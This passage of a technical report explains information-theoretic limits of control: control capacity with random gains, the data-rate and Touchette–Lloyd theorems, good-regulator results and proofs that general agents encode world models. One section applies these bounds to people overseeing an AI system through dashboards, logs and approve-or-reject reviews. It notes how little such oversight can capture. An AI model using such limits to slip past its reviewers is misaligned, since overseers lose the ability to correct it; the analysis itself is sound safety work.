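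Partial information about the sign also helps. Suppose the controller receives a report of the sign before each push, and the report is right nine times in ten, like the friend's report about the coin. Given the report, the gain has a mean of 0.8 in the reported direction and a variance of 0.36. The control capacity is then about 0.74 bits, enough to offset growth factors below 1.67. If the report is right only three times in four, the capacity falls to 0.21 bits and the limit on the growth factor falls to 1.15.

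The more accurate report contains only 0.53 bits of information but adds 0.74 bits of control capacity. This is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd bound, because that bound limits how much uncertainty about a state each bit of observation can remove, while second-moment capacity concerns the average of X². Ranade and Sahai found that the value of information about the gain also depends on what the controller already knows. They took gains spread evenly over an interval and told the controller which half of the interval the next gain lay in, then which quarter, and so on. When the mean was small relative to the spread, the first bit was the most valuable because it often revealed the gain's sign, and under a weaker criterion of stability it added slightly more than one bit of capacity. When the mean equalled the standard deviation, the first bit added less than the second, a result they left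 for further investigation. After several bits, each further bit added about one bit of capacity.

### What counts as stable

A controller that can't learn the sign can instead bet on +1 every time by applying −X. Each bet has a one-half chance of bringing the state to zero, where it stays. Otherwise the push doubles the deviation and the system then multiplies it by a. If a is 1.5 and the state starts at 1, the chance that all of the first ten bets fail is 1 in 1,024, but in that case the state reaches 59,049. The average of X² after ten steps is about 3.4 million, compared with about 3,300 if the controller had done nothing. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss has the same problem, because a win will almost certainly come but the losses before it have no upper limit.

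This policy fails badly by the second-moment criterion but succeeds by a weaker one, because the probability that the state is nonzero soon becomes negligible. Ranade and Sahai therefore define a range of control capacities. The weakest is the "Shannon" capacity, which uses the average of log|X| and so gives rare large deviations much less weight than the average of X² does. It is infinite for the gain of ±1. The strictest is the "zero-error" capacity, which requires the state to stay within a fixed range with certainty and is zero for the same gain.

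The difference is less extreme when the gain is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. Ranade and Sahai's formulas then give these limits.

| What the controller requires | Growth factors it can offset |
|---|---|
| The state never leaves some fixed range | up to 2 |
| The average of X² stays bounded | below 3.61 |
| The average of log\|X\| stays bounded | below about 6.0 |

The first limit is easy to check. If the controller applies −X, the worst gains leave half the deviation, so the state never grows if the system at most doubles it. Ranade and Sahai show that beyond the last limit, the probability that the state exceeds any given bound approaches 1 under every policy.

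The right criterion depends on what the controller cares about. The weakest may be enough for someone who runs many small independent systems and can replace the few that fail. The operators of a single reactor cannot accept a policy that nearly always works but occasionally fails on an enormous scale, so the strict criterion is closer to what they need. But the strict criterion can be impossible to meet. If the gain follows a bell-shaped distribution, any push has some chance, however small, of sending the state past any bound, so the zero-error capacity is zero.

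### The matching limit on observation

So far the controller has seen the state exactly. The data-rate theorem covers the opposite case, in which the interventions are reliable but information about the state reaches the controller through a channel that carries only R bits per step. Ranade and Sahai state it for the system

X[n+1] = aX[n] + U[n] + W[n]

where W is a random disturbance between 0 and 1. The controller can stabilise the system if R is greater than log₂|a|, and no policy can do so with a lower rate.

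They explain this by writing the state in binary. If a is 2, each step moves every digit one place to the left, so a random digit, set by the disturbance, moves from the fractional part into the whole part. To keep the whole part from getting longer, the controller has to cancel one digit per step, which requires knowing that digit. If a is 8, three new digits enter the whole part at each step, so the controller needs three bits per step.

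A growing system thus requires the same log₂|a| bits per step from the observations and from the interventions, and spare capacity in one can't make up for too little in the other. Engineers can encode a message to protect it against a noisy channel, but they can't protect a push against an unreliable valve this way. *When multiplicative noise stymies control* (2016) studies a further case, in which the sensor multiplies the state by an unpredictable factor before passing it to the controller.

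### Several quantities at once

Ranade and Sahai's system has one quantity to control. With more, a controller may fail even if it knows the exact effect of each push before making it. Arya, Chiu and Ranade (2021), in *Stabilizability of Vector Systems with Uniform Actuation Unpredictability*, study a state that is a point in a plane, with growth factors λ₁ and λ₂ along its two axes. At each step the controller can push only along one line, whose direction changes at random. It sees the direction before it chooses how hard to push. Even so, it can keep the average squared distance bounded only if

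1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂² ≥ 1

If both growth factors are equal, they can be at most 1.41. With one quantity, a controller that knew the gain in advance could offset any growth. In the plane, each push can correct only the deviation along its own line, and the rest keeps growing. The controller can't plan ahead because it doesn't know the next direction. If it did, it could choose two pushes together and, unless their effects lay along the same line, bring the state to zero in two steps, by the same reasoning as in Kalman's rank test.

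Lost commands become more serious for the same reason. With one quantity that doubles at each step, a controller can tolerate losing up to a quarter of its commands. For two quantities with growth factors λ₁ and λ₂ and one actuator, Arya and colleagues cite the condition that the probability of loss times λ₁²λ₂² be at most 1. If one quantity doubles at each step and the other grows by half, the tolerable loss falls from one command in four to one in nine. Estimating the state of such a system from unreliable measurements is easier, because an observer can revise an old estimate when new data arrive, while a controller can't undo a command it has already applied. The limit for estimation depends only on the fastest growth factor.

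Planning can also help with a single quantity if the system's present response helps predict its future response. In an example from Barratt and Boyd, a system switches between two modes. In one, the state grows by 20% a step and a push has its normal effect. In the other, the state shrinks by 20% a step and a push has the opposite effect. The controller always knows the present mode, which has an 80% chance of continuing at each step. In simulations, a policy that accounted for the switching had an average penalty of 16.2, compared with 18.5 for one that treated each mode as permanent.

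### Robust and adaptive control

The threshold is so severe partly because the gain changes at every step. Many real gains are unknown but constant or slow to change, and engineers have two main ways of dealing with them.

In robust control, engineers look for one policy that works for every gain in a plausible range. Suppose that a is 1.5 and the controller always applies −X. If the true gain is b, the state is multiplied by 1.5(1 − b) at each step, so it shrinks for any b between 0.33 and 1.67. The controller doesn't need to estimate b. Engineers call this tolerance a gain margin, and it narrows as a increases. If a is 3, the same policy works only for gains between 0.67 and 1.33. Athans (1984), in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, a history of his group's research at MIT, reports that optimal policies for a class of nonlinear systems had excellent gain margins. He also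 describes the group's move towards robust, adaptive and fault-tolerant control in the late 1970s, when the general theory was well understood and its practical difficulties were becoming apparent.

A fixed proportional policy can't reliably stabilise the system if the gain may be either +1 or −1, because whatever shrinks the deviation in one case enlarges it in the other. Adaptive control can, because it estimates the system's response from its behaviour and adjusts the policy to match. Suppose that the sign never changes, a is 1.5 and the state is 1. The controller makes a test push of 0.1. If the state is then 1.65, the gain is +1, and if it is 1.35, the gain is −1. Either way, the controller can bring the state to zero at the next step. If the measurements are noisy, it may need a larger push or several pushes, which disturb the system more.

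Adaptive control depends on a gain that lasts long enough for the controller to learn it and use it. If the gain is new at each step, the controller can learn only its probability distribution from experience. *Provably stable learning control of linear dynamics with multiplicative noise* (2022) belongs to a line of research on controllers that have to learn such systems from data. Having the distribution lets a controller choose the right degree of caution, but Ranade and Sahai's controller has it from the start and still can't exceed its control capacity. Learning also takes time, during which an unstable system keeps growing. A controller with unlimited force can make up for the delay, but one with limited force may learn what to do too late to do enough, like the staff who were deleting copies of the malicious program.

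## A lock with an unknown combination: what information adds to action

Someone who finds a four-digit lock can enter any of 10,000 codes. One code always opens it, but they don't know which. If every code is equally likely, t distinct tries succeed with probability t/10,000, so a single try has a 0.01% chance. If the lock allows unlimited tries and each takes three seconds, they can open it within 8 hours and 20 minutes by trying every code.

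Information can replace most of those tries. The code contains log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits of information, which is about 3.3 bits per digit. For a holder with one try, learning the first digit raises the chance of opening the lock from 0.01% to 0.1%, and learning the last raises it from 10% to 100%. Each digit multiplies the chance by ten, so the last one provides about nine-tenths of the total gain. A holder with ten tries needs only three digits to be certain of opening the lock.

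### Having a strategy and knowing which it is

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, noted that most AI work on planning assumed that the agent knew everything relevant to its task. A fuller text of the paper, in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (Moore, Croft and colleagues, 1985), describes the usual rule that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to take some action that would achieve it. By this rule, anyone who can turn a dial can open any safe. Moore instead asked whether the agent knows what action to take. The holder of the lock knows that entering the code will open it, but not whether that means entering 4821 or 4822.

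The holder knows that some code works but doesn't know which one. Philosophers call knowing that some code works *de dicto* knowledge, and knowing that a particular code works *de re* knowledge. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) illustrates the difference with a game in which one player secretly chooses 0 or 1 and the other then tries to choose the opposite number. The second player always knows that there is a winning move, but not which move it is.

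An agent can also have a strategy without knowing that it has one. A holder who suspects that the keypad is disconnected doesn't know that any code works, even if one does. In *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019), a group therefore has the power to do something only if it has a strategy for doing it, knows that it has one, and knows what that strategy is.

Logicians have tried several ways to build this into a definition of ability. One is to allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent can't tell apart. This excludes "enter whatever the code is", but not "enter 4821", which works if the code is 4821. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) describes two standards for such strategies. Under objective ability, a strategy needs to succeed only from the actual starting state, so the holder counts as able to open the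 lock. Under subjective ability, it must succeed from every starting state that the agent considers possible. No single entry opens the lock in all of those states, so a holder with one try counts as unable to open it.

*Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) studies a logic in which knowing how to do something means having a linear plan for it, a fixed sequence of actions that works from every starting state in question. In this report's terms, that is blind control. A holder with 10,000 tries knows how to open the lock in this sense if it stays open once opened, because entering every code in turn always works. A holder with one try and a slip of paper with the code on it does not, because the right entry depends on the code on the slip. Moore counts that person as able to open the lock, since they will know what to enter after reading the slip.

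### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

These definitions divide agents into able and unable. A theorem first published in 2000 by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gives a measure of how much having information can help, though success here means only reducing uncertainty.

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, C the action it chooses and X′ the state afterwards. The controller reduces the entropy of the state by H(X) − H(X′). In the more precise form given by Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, the theorem is

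H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C)

Here B is the most entropy that any blind controller with the same actions could remove, starting from any probability distribution over the states. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is zero for a blind controller.

The proof treats a feedback controller as a collection of blind ones.

1. Take only the cases in which the controller chooses a particular action c. In those cases, it does just what a blind controller that always chose c would do if the state started with the distribution it has in those cases. It therefore can't remove more than B.
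2. This holds for every action, so it also holds on average: H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ B, where H(X|C) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action.
3. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and therefore at least H(X|C) − B.
4. The entropy removed, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X|C) + B. The difference H(X) − H(X|C) is by definition the mutual information I(X; C), which gives the theorem.

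### A bit that the controller can flip

Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller who wants it to be 0 can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action helps a blind controller, because the bit will still be equally likely to be 0 or 1. B is zero, since flipping a bit never makes it more predictable.

If the controller gets a reading of the bit that is right nine times in ten, and flips the bit whenever the reading is 1, the bit ends up as 0 with probability 0.9. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the information in the reading and is the maximum possible under the theorem.

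A button that always reset the bit to 0 would remove the whole bit of entropy without any need to read the bit first, so B would be 1. The button works like the wall that stopped the vehicle at its mark however hard the wind blew. A controller needs information about the state only to the extent that its actions alone can't bring different states to the same result.

Controllers often get less from their information than the theorem allows. If the bit starts as 0 nine times in ten, the same reading contains 0.21 bits of information about it. But a controller that flips the bit whenever the reading is 1 still gets 0 nine times in ten, so it gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd also consider a controller that measures a quantity's deviation from its target and subtracts the measurement from the quantity. If the deviation and the sensor's error are both normally distributed with the same variance,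 the measurement contains half a bit of information about the deviation. Subtracting all of it replaces the deviation with the sensor's error, which is just as large on average. Subtracting half of it reduces the uncertainty by the full half-bit.

When every available action makes the state less predictable, B is negative, and the controller needs information just to stop uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated this with the logistic map,

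x(next) = rx(1 − x)

which is chaotic when r is 3.7825. A state at exactly 0.7355 would stay there, but small deviations from that point grow by a factor of about 1.78 a step. Their controller watched the state and adjusted r slightly whenever the state came near the point. It held the state there from shortly after step 50 until step 150, when they switched it off and the instability returned at once. Near that point, any such controller needs at least log₂ 1.78, or 0.83, bits per step, which is also what the data-rate theorem requires.

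### Less uncertainty is not the same as success

A controller that flips the bit whenever the reading is 0 ends up with 1, the wrong result, 90% of the time. But it removes 0.53 bits of entropy, so by the theorem's measure it does as well as the controller that succeeds.

Mutual information doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose someone knows the code of the four-digit lock but adds 1 to every digit before entering it, with 9 becoming 0. Their entry shares all 13.3 bits with the code, since anyone who knew the rule could work out the code from it, but it never opens the lock. Touchette and Lloyd, who introduced the theorem in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy, but they call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. That is true of many tasks, such as holding a temperature steady, but not of running a lottery, where the organiser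 wants the result to be as unpredictable as possible.

### Why the blind term covers every starting point

B is the best that a blind controller could do across all starting distributions, including some much easier than the one at hand.

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, gives an example equivalent to a lock with a code of five binary digits. Entering the right code changes it to 00000, and entering any other code leaves it unchanged. If all 32 codes are equally likely, a blind controller can remove only 0.06 bits of entropy. But if the code were equally likely to be 00000 or 11111, a blind controller could enter 11111 and be sure that the code was 00000 afterwards. That removes 1 bit, the most a blind controller can remove, so B is 1.

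Suppose that all 32 codes are equally likely, and that a controller sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last. It removes 2.17 bits. An observer who knows only this figure can subtract B and conclude that the controller's entries share at least 1.17 bits with the code, though they actually share 4. The theorem can show that a controller is using information, but it may greatly understate how much.

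In a harsher version of the example, a wrong entry makes the lock choose a new code at random from all those except 00000. B is then zero, because a blind controller can't reduce uncertainty and avoids adding to it only if it already knows the code. Suppose the code is equally likely to be either of two, so that the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A controller that observes which one it is reduces the uncertainty to zero. A blind controller has to guess, and because a wrong guess scrambles the code, it ends with 3.48 bits of uncertainty, so 1 bit of observation makes a difference of 3.48 bits.

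This is consistent with the theorem, since the informed controller removed 1 bit with 1 bit of information and B is zero. But it shows that the theorem would be false if B meant the best blind result from the controller's own starting point. The reason is in the first step of the proof, which compares the controller with a blind one that starts from the cases in which c was chosen, where the state may be much less uncertain than at the outset.

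### How much one bit of observation can unlock

Reducing uncertainty is also different from having a wide choice of outcomes, and a little information can increase that choice by far more than it reduces uncertainty. Suppose the four-digit lock guards a panel of 20 switches. The holder has one attempt to submit a code together with a setting for every switch. If the code is right, the switches move to those settings; otherwise, they all stay off.

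A holder who knows the code can set the switches in any of about a million ways, which is 20 bits of choice. For a holder who doesn't, the settings take effect only one time in 10,000, so the channel from their choice to the switches has a capacity of about 0.002 bits. Learning the 13.3 bits of the code therefore raises the capacity by almost 20 bits. With a million switches, the same 13.3 bits would raise it by almost a million bits. There is no general limit to how much choice one bit of observation can add, as with the controller whose control capacity rose from zero to infinity when it learned the sign of its next push.

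The code has this power only because somebody built a panel that responds to anyone who enters the code. The holder also needs to know what the switches do, just as the person with the tea and coffee buttons needed labels.

### A bound for goals

*Proof Explained* asks whether something like the theorem holds for expected utility, which measures how well a controller achieves its goal. Replacing entropy with utility gives a bound that is true but useless. Suppose opening the lock is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The blind term would be the best result any blind controller could get from any starting distribution, including one where the code is certain to be 4821. A blind controller that always enters 4821 would then score 1. No controller can score higher, so the bound rules nothing out, however little information a controller has.

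The same happens with any utility. Expected utility is an average over combinations of state and action, so it can't exceed the utility of the best combination. A blind controller can always achieve that utility if it can choose its starting state. Entropy is different because a mixture of predictable outcomes can be unpredictable.

A useful bound for goals requires comparing the controller with blind controllers that face the same starting distribution. It also requires a measure of failure in bits, such as −log₂ p, where p is the probability of success in a given state. This measure is 0 if success is certain and 1 bit if p is one half. The controller's loss is the average of this measure over the states. A controller that always succeeds must then have at least as much mutual information with the state as the loss of the best blind controller.

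To see why, imagine a blind copy of the successful controller, which takes each action as often overall as the original does but without looking at the state. Suppose that in a given state, the copy has probability q of picking an action that works. The original always picks one that works, so looking at the state narrows its choice to actions that the copy picks a fraction q of the time, which takes at least −log₂ q bits. The average of this over the states is at least the copy's loss, and the best blind controller's loss is no higher than the copy's.

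The best blind controller for the lock enters a random code and succeeds one time in 10,000 whatever the right code is, so its loss is 13.3 bits. A controller that always opens the lock on its only try therefore needs all 13.3 bits of the code. A controller that may occasionally fail needs somewhat less, and the bound requires a correction.

The goal-based bound can detect the use of information in cases where the Touchette–Lloyd theorem can't. Suppose it rains half the time, and someone can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. They want to go out with an umbrella only if it rains, and the outcome is whether they succeed. Staying at home makes failure certain, which leaves zero entropy in the outcome, so a blind policy can remove as much entropy as any other. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore can't show whether someone who always succeeds has looked at the weather.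 Under the goal-based measure, the best blind policy is to go out and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. Someone who always succeeds must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather, and someone who succeeds 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits.

All of these bounds concern information about the state. A controller also needs to know how the system responds, which *Proof Explained* lists as further work. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, study the related question of how much an optimal policy reveals about a system with n states and m actions. They assume that an observer starts out treating every way the actions could move the system between states as equally likely. If the observer then sees a deterministic policy that is optimal for some reward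 that isn't the same everywhere, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the system. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits. An observer can infer this much from the policy whether its maker worked the information out or came upon the policy by luck.

### A person who sees part of an AI system's state

Suppose a fault in an AI system has eight equally likely causes, each needing a different repair, and an engineer has time to try only one. A dashboard shows whether the cause is among the first four or the last four. The engineer can then succeed one time in four, compared with one in eight without the dashboard. The engineer would need 3 bits of information to succeed every time, and the dashboard provides only 1, however carefully they read it.

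The bounds count only information that is reflected in the action. A reviewer might read the complete record of what an AI system has done, but if they can only approve or reject, their decision can carry at most 1 bit of information about the system's state. With eight possible decisions, it could carry up to 3 bits.

Information is also useless to someone who can't interpret it. Moore's example is litmus paper. To find out whether a solution is acid, a person has to know that somebody dipped the paper in it, what colour the paper turned and how the colour depends on acidity. Someone who only sees red paper on a table learns nothing about the solution. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the display that showed whether the valve had power. An engineer reading an AI system's log needs to know how the log depends on what the system did, and whether different behaviour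 could have produced the same log.

People who can observe little of a system's state can compensate with interventions that work in any state. For example, restoring the AI system from a clean backup could remove any of the eight faults without a diagnosis, because the system ends up in the same state whichever fault it had. In the theorem's terms, such an intervention raises B, so the engineer needs less information. But if the backup contains one of the eight faults, the system will have that fault after every restore.

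## The thermostat and the general agent: whether control requires a model

A room thermostat controls the temperature with almost no information about how the room responds. Suppose it checks the temperature once a minute, turns the heating on if the room is below 20 °C and turns it off otherwise. If the room warms by 0.2 °C a minute with the heating on and cools by 0.1 °C a minute with it off, the temperature stays between 19.9 and 20.2 °C. If the weather gets colder, so that the room warms by only 0.1 °C a minute and cools by 0.2 °C, the temperature stays between 19.8 and 20.1 °C. The thermostat has no representation of the weather, the walls or the boiler, and it doesn't predict the temperature a minute later.

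The person who installed the thermostat did need to know which way the device it controlled would move the temperature, because a thermostat that switched on an air conditioner instead of a heater would make a cold room colder. The installer also relied on the heat arriving promptly. If the radiators responded 15 minutes late, the room would keep warming for 15 minutes after the thermostat turned the heating off and keep cooling for 15 minutes after it turned the heating on, so the temperature would swing between 18.5 and 23 °C.

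### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that control always requires a model. They wrote that engineers had until then regarded making a model as one option among many, and that their theorem made it compulsory. They concluded that the brain must also make models, since they took it to be a regulator for its owner's survival.

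In their setup, S is what happens in the system, R is what the regulator does, and together they determine the outcome Z. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. For example, S could be the weather, R the heating and Z the indoor temperature.

| | Heating on high | Heating on low |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild day | 30 °C | 20 °C |

Suppose that cold and mild days are equally common. A regulator that chooses low on mild days, and low or high with equal probability on cold days, gets 20 °C three-quarters of the time and 10 °C otherwise, so the temperature has 0.81 bits of entropy. If it always chooses high on cold days, the entropy is zero.

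The proof generalises this. If a regulator randomises between two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still randomise between actions that produce the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state. In the example, the function maps cold to high and mild to low. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

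The theorem assumes that the regulator sees the state exactly, that the state and the action fully determine the outcome, and that the states keep roughly the same frequencies over time. It covers only the best possible regulators, not those that are merely good enough. Although the paper's title refers to "every" good regulator, Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators, the unnecessarily complex ones, are not models.

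### Why the title claims too much

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks he has probably never seen a mathematics paper with a more misleading title and summary than the one that introduced the theorem. Modeling usually means reconstructing a system's variables or structure from partial information, but a regulator that sees the whole state has nothing to reconstruct. Under the theorem, it could copy its input to its output and still count as a model, however complex the system.

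*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the function can even be constant. If the building were so well insulated that low heating gave 20 °C on every day of the year, a regulator that always chose low would be a "model" of the weather, even though the weather had no effect on its choice.

It is also unclear whether the theorem covers thermostats. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. In their example, when a cow's blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if someone drives ice-cold air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Regulation by error can never be perfect, because an error must occur before the regulator can respond. Conant and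 Ashby call it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", but they say their theorem still applies to it.

A commenter on Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) disagreed. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, while the regulator in the theorem measures the system but not the outcome. One way to apply the theorem anyway is to consider one minute at a time and treat the current temperature as part of the state. The thermostat's action is then a function of the state, so the thermostat qualifies as a model, but this shows only that it doesn't act at random.

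### When the model has to be inside

Wentworth first repairs the theorem for a regulator that sees only data that give evidence about the state. He also changes the regulator's goal from minimizing entropy to maximizing expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then takes the same action for any two sets of data that imply the same probabilities for the state. It behaves as if it computed those probabilities and chose its action from them alone.

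Wentworth was not sure whether this also held for a regulator that minimises entropy. A regulator that maximises utility can choose its response to each set of data separately, but one that minimises entropy has to coordinate its responses across them. Suppose two readings are equally likely, and after either one the regulator can fix the outcome at either 1 or 2. If it chooses 1 after the first reading and 2 after the second, the outcome has zero entropy once the reading is known but one bit of entropy overall.

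Harwood proves the result holds even if chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions after some reading. Its distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other after that reading. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts, and greater if the parts differ. One of the two fixed choices therefore does at least as well as randomising. The same reasoning applies when the regulator takes different actions after two readings that imply the same probabilities for the state.

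Harwood stresses that this result concerns behaviour. The regulator acts as if it calculated probabilities, but it may contain only a table of readings and actions.

Wentworth goes further and gives four conditions under which an optimal regulator must contain a model:

- it makes the best possible decisions;
- its information arrives in stages, so that it has to store the earlier part until it decides;
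- it stores as little as it can without making worse decisions;
- the later information can present it with many different problems, so that any two beliefs about the state would call for different actions in at least one of them.

Suppose a regulator reads some weather instruments in the evening, and the next morning it is offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains that day. If the price is always 50p, the regulator needs to store only whether the chance of rain is above one half, which takes one bit. If the price could be anything from £0 to £1, it needs to store more. Readings that imply a 30% chance of rain and readings that imply a 40% chance call for different decisions at a price of 35p, so it must store something different in each case. It doesn't need to distinguish between two sets of readings that both imply 30%. It therefore stores the probability of rain, in some encoding.

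These conditions don't apply to a thermostat, which faces the same problem every minute and has nothing to store. One commenter on Wentworth's post took the theorem to mean that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build and use models of their environments. That is plausible, but the theorem shows it only for a regulator that is exactly optimal and wastes no memory, and trained networks generally meet neither requirement. The model in the theorem is also a belief about the state, so it covers how the system responds only if the unknown state includes facts about the response, such as which way a lever moves the water temperature.

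### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a regulator succeeds, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They give up the search for a model inside the regulator.

For example, suppose a simpler thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree in each step with the heating on and cools by one degree with it off. The goal is to keep the room between 18 and 21 °C. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heating on if the room is below 20 °C and off otherwise. If the heating is on at 19 °C, the room warms to 20, the thermostat turns the heating off, the room cools to 19, and the cycle repeats forever. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that it is now 19 °C and "off" as the belief that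 it is now 20 °C. These beliefs change as they should, since a room at 19 °C with the heating on will next be at 20 °C.

Other interpretations fit too. The thermostat also keeps the room within range forever if it starts with the heating on at 18, 19 or 20 °C, or off at 19, 20 or 21 °C. An observer who starts with this larger set of states can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is between 18 and 20 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 19 and 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the device, though the regularities that allow the interpretation are real.

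Their theorem needs very few assumptions. It covers any regulator that keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable range, as long as both change in discrete steps and without randomness. The regulator may see only part of its environment. Because the theorem is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop succeeds at holding a door open, so an observer can interpret it as believing that all is well and will remain so. The theorem also covers a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and the beliefs attributed to the detective would reflect real knowledge of the case. Finding out whether a particular regulator can predict anything therefore requires looking at how its state changes with what it observes.

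Control engineers have a narrower result, the internal model principle, which Virgo and colleagues trace to a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. Roughly, a feedback controller that completely cancels a persistent disturbance, even if the system's parameters are slightly off, must contain something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. Suppose a room steadily loses 1 kW of heat, and a heater supplies 0.5 kW for every degree the room is below its target. The room settles 2 °C below the target, where the heater supplies the 1 kW being lost. A controller that adds up the shortfall over time keeps raising the heat until the shortfall is zero, and then holds it at 1 kW. Its running total stays constant when there is no error, which matches the constant heat loss. To cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every day, a controller would need a component that oscillates with a period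 of 24 hours. In both cases, the controller must contain the disturbance's pattern but not its size, which feedback supplies. The on–off thermostat needs no such component because its owner accepts small swings in temperature.

### Agents that can reach many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The thermostat is a simple example of what he had in mind. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent could not achieve a wide range of goals without such a representation.

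The agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the current state and does not randomise its choices. People give it goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

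They show that anyone who has the policy of such an agent can estimate every transition probability in the environment. If P is the true probability of a transition and the agent can handle goals up to depth n, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.2, the failure rate is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth. With an agent that could handle goals about a hundred times as deep, it would be within 0.006. With an agent whose failure rate is 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success, it would still be within 0.18 at a depth of 101.

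The bound is much less informative about rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the estimated probability of a transition that happens one time in a thousand can be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the actual probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

### Reading the probabilities off the policy

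The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the times a robot presses it. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks the robot to press the button ten times and make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these results, say left for "at most r" and right for "more than r".

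If r is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the better bet is "more than 2". If r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so the better bet is "at most 3". As the observer raises r from 0, an optimal robot switches from right to left at 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 35% of the time, and more presses would narrow the range. The observer needs only the first move for each value of r, so nobody has to press the button.

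A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot might switch at 2, because "at most 2" is still 62% as likely to win as the better bet. It could not switch at 1 or wait until 4, because either would fall below its guaranteed standard.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience and repeated each experiment ten times. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions do not hold, at least in an environment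 this small.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose one button opens the door 30% of the time and another 20%, and the robot's only goal is for the door to be open after its next move. An optimal robot presses the first button. It would press the same one if the probabilities were 90% and 80%, so its choice shows which button is better but not how good either is. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal one-step agent gives no bound on any individual transition probability. Their proof about deeper goals relies on repetition, because the best bet on the outcome of ten presses depends on the actual probability.

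The theorem shows only that the policy encodes the probabilities. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses them to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense. The probabilities also leave out some causal facts. If two gauges always move together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one drives the other, until someone disconnects one of them. An earlier paper by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

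### Randomising agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that don't see the whole state. For these, the failure rate must be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half of the better bet's chance of success, and we would learn nothing from its choices. Below that rate, the robot has to choose the better bet more often than the other whenever their chances of success differ enough. With a transition probability of 0.2, a failure rate of 0.1 and 100 trials, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth.

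Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the door opens 20% of the time. An optimal robot would rather bet on seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row (a 17% chance). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between 0.188 and 0.203.

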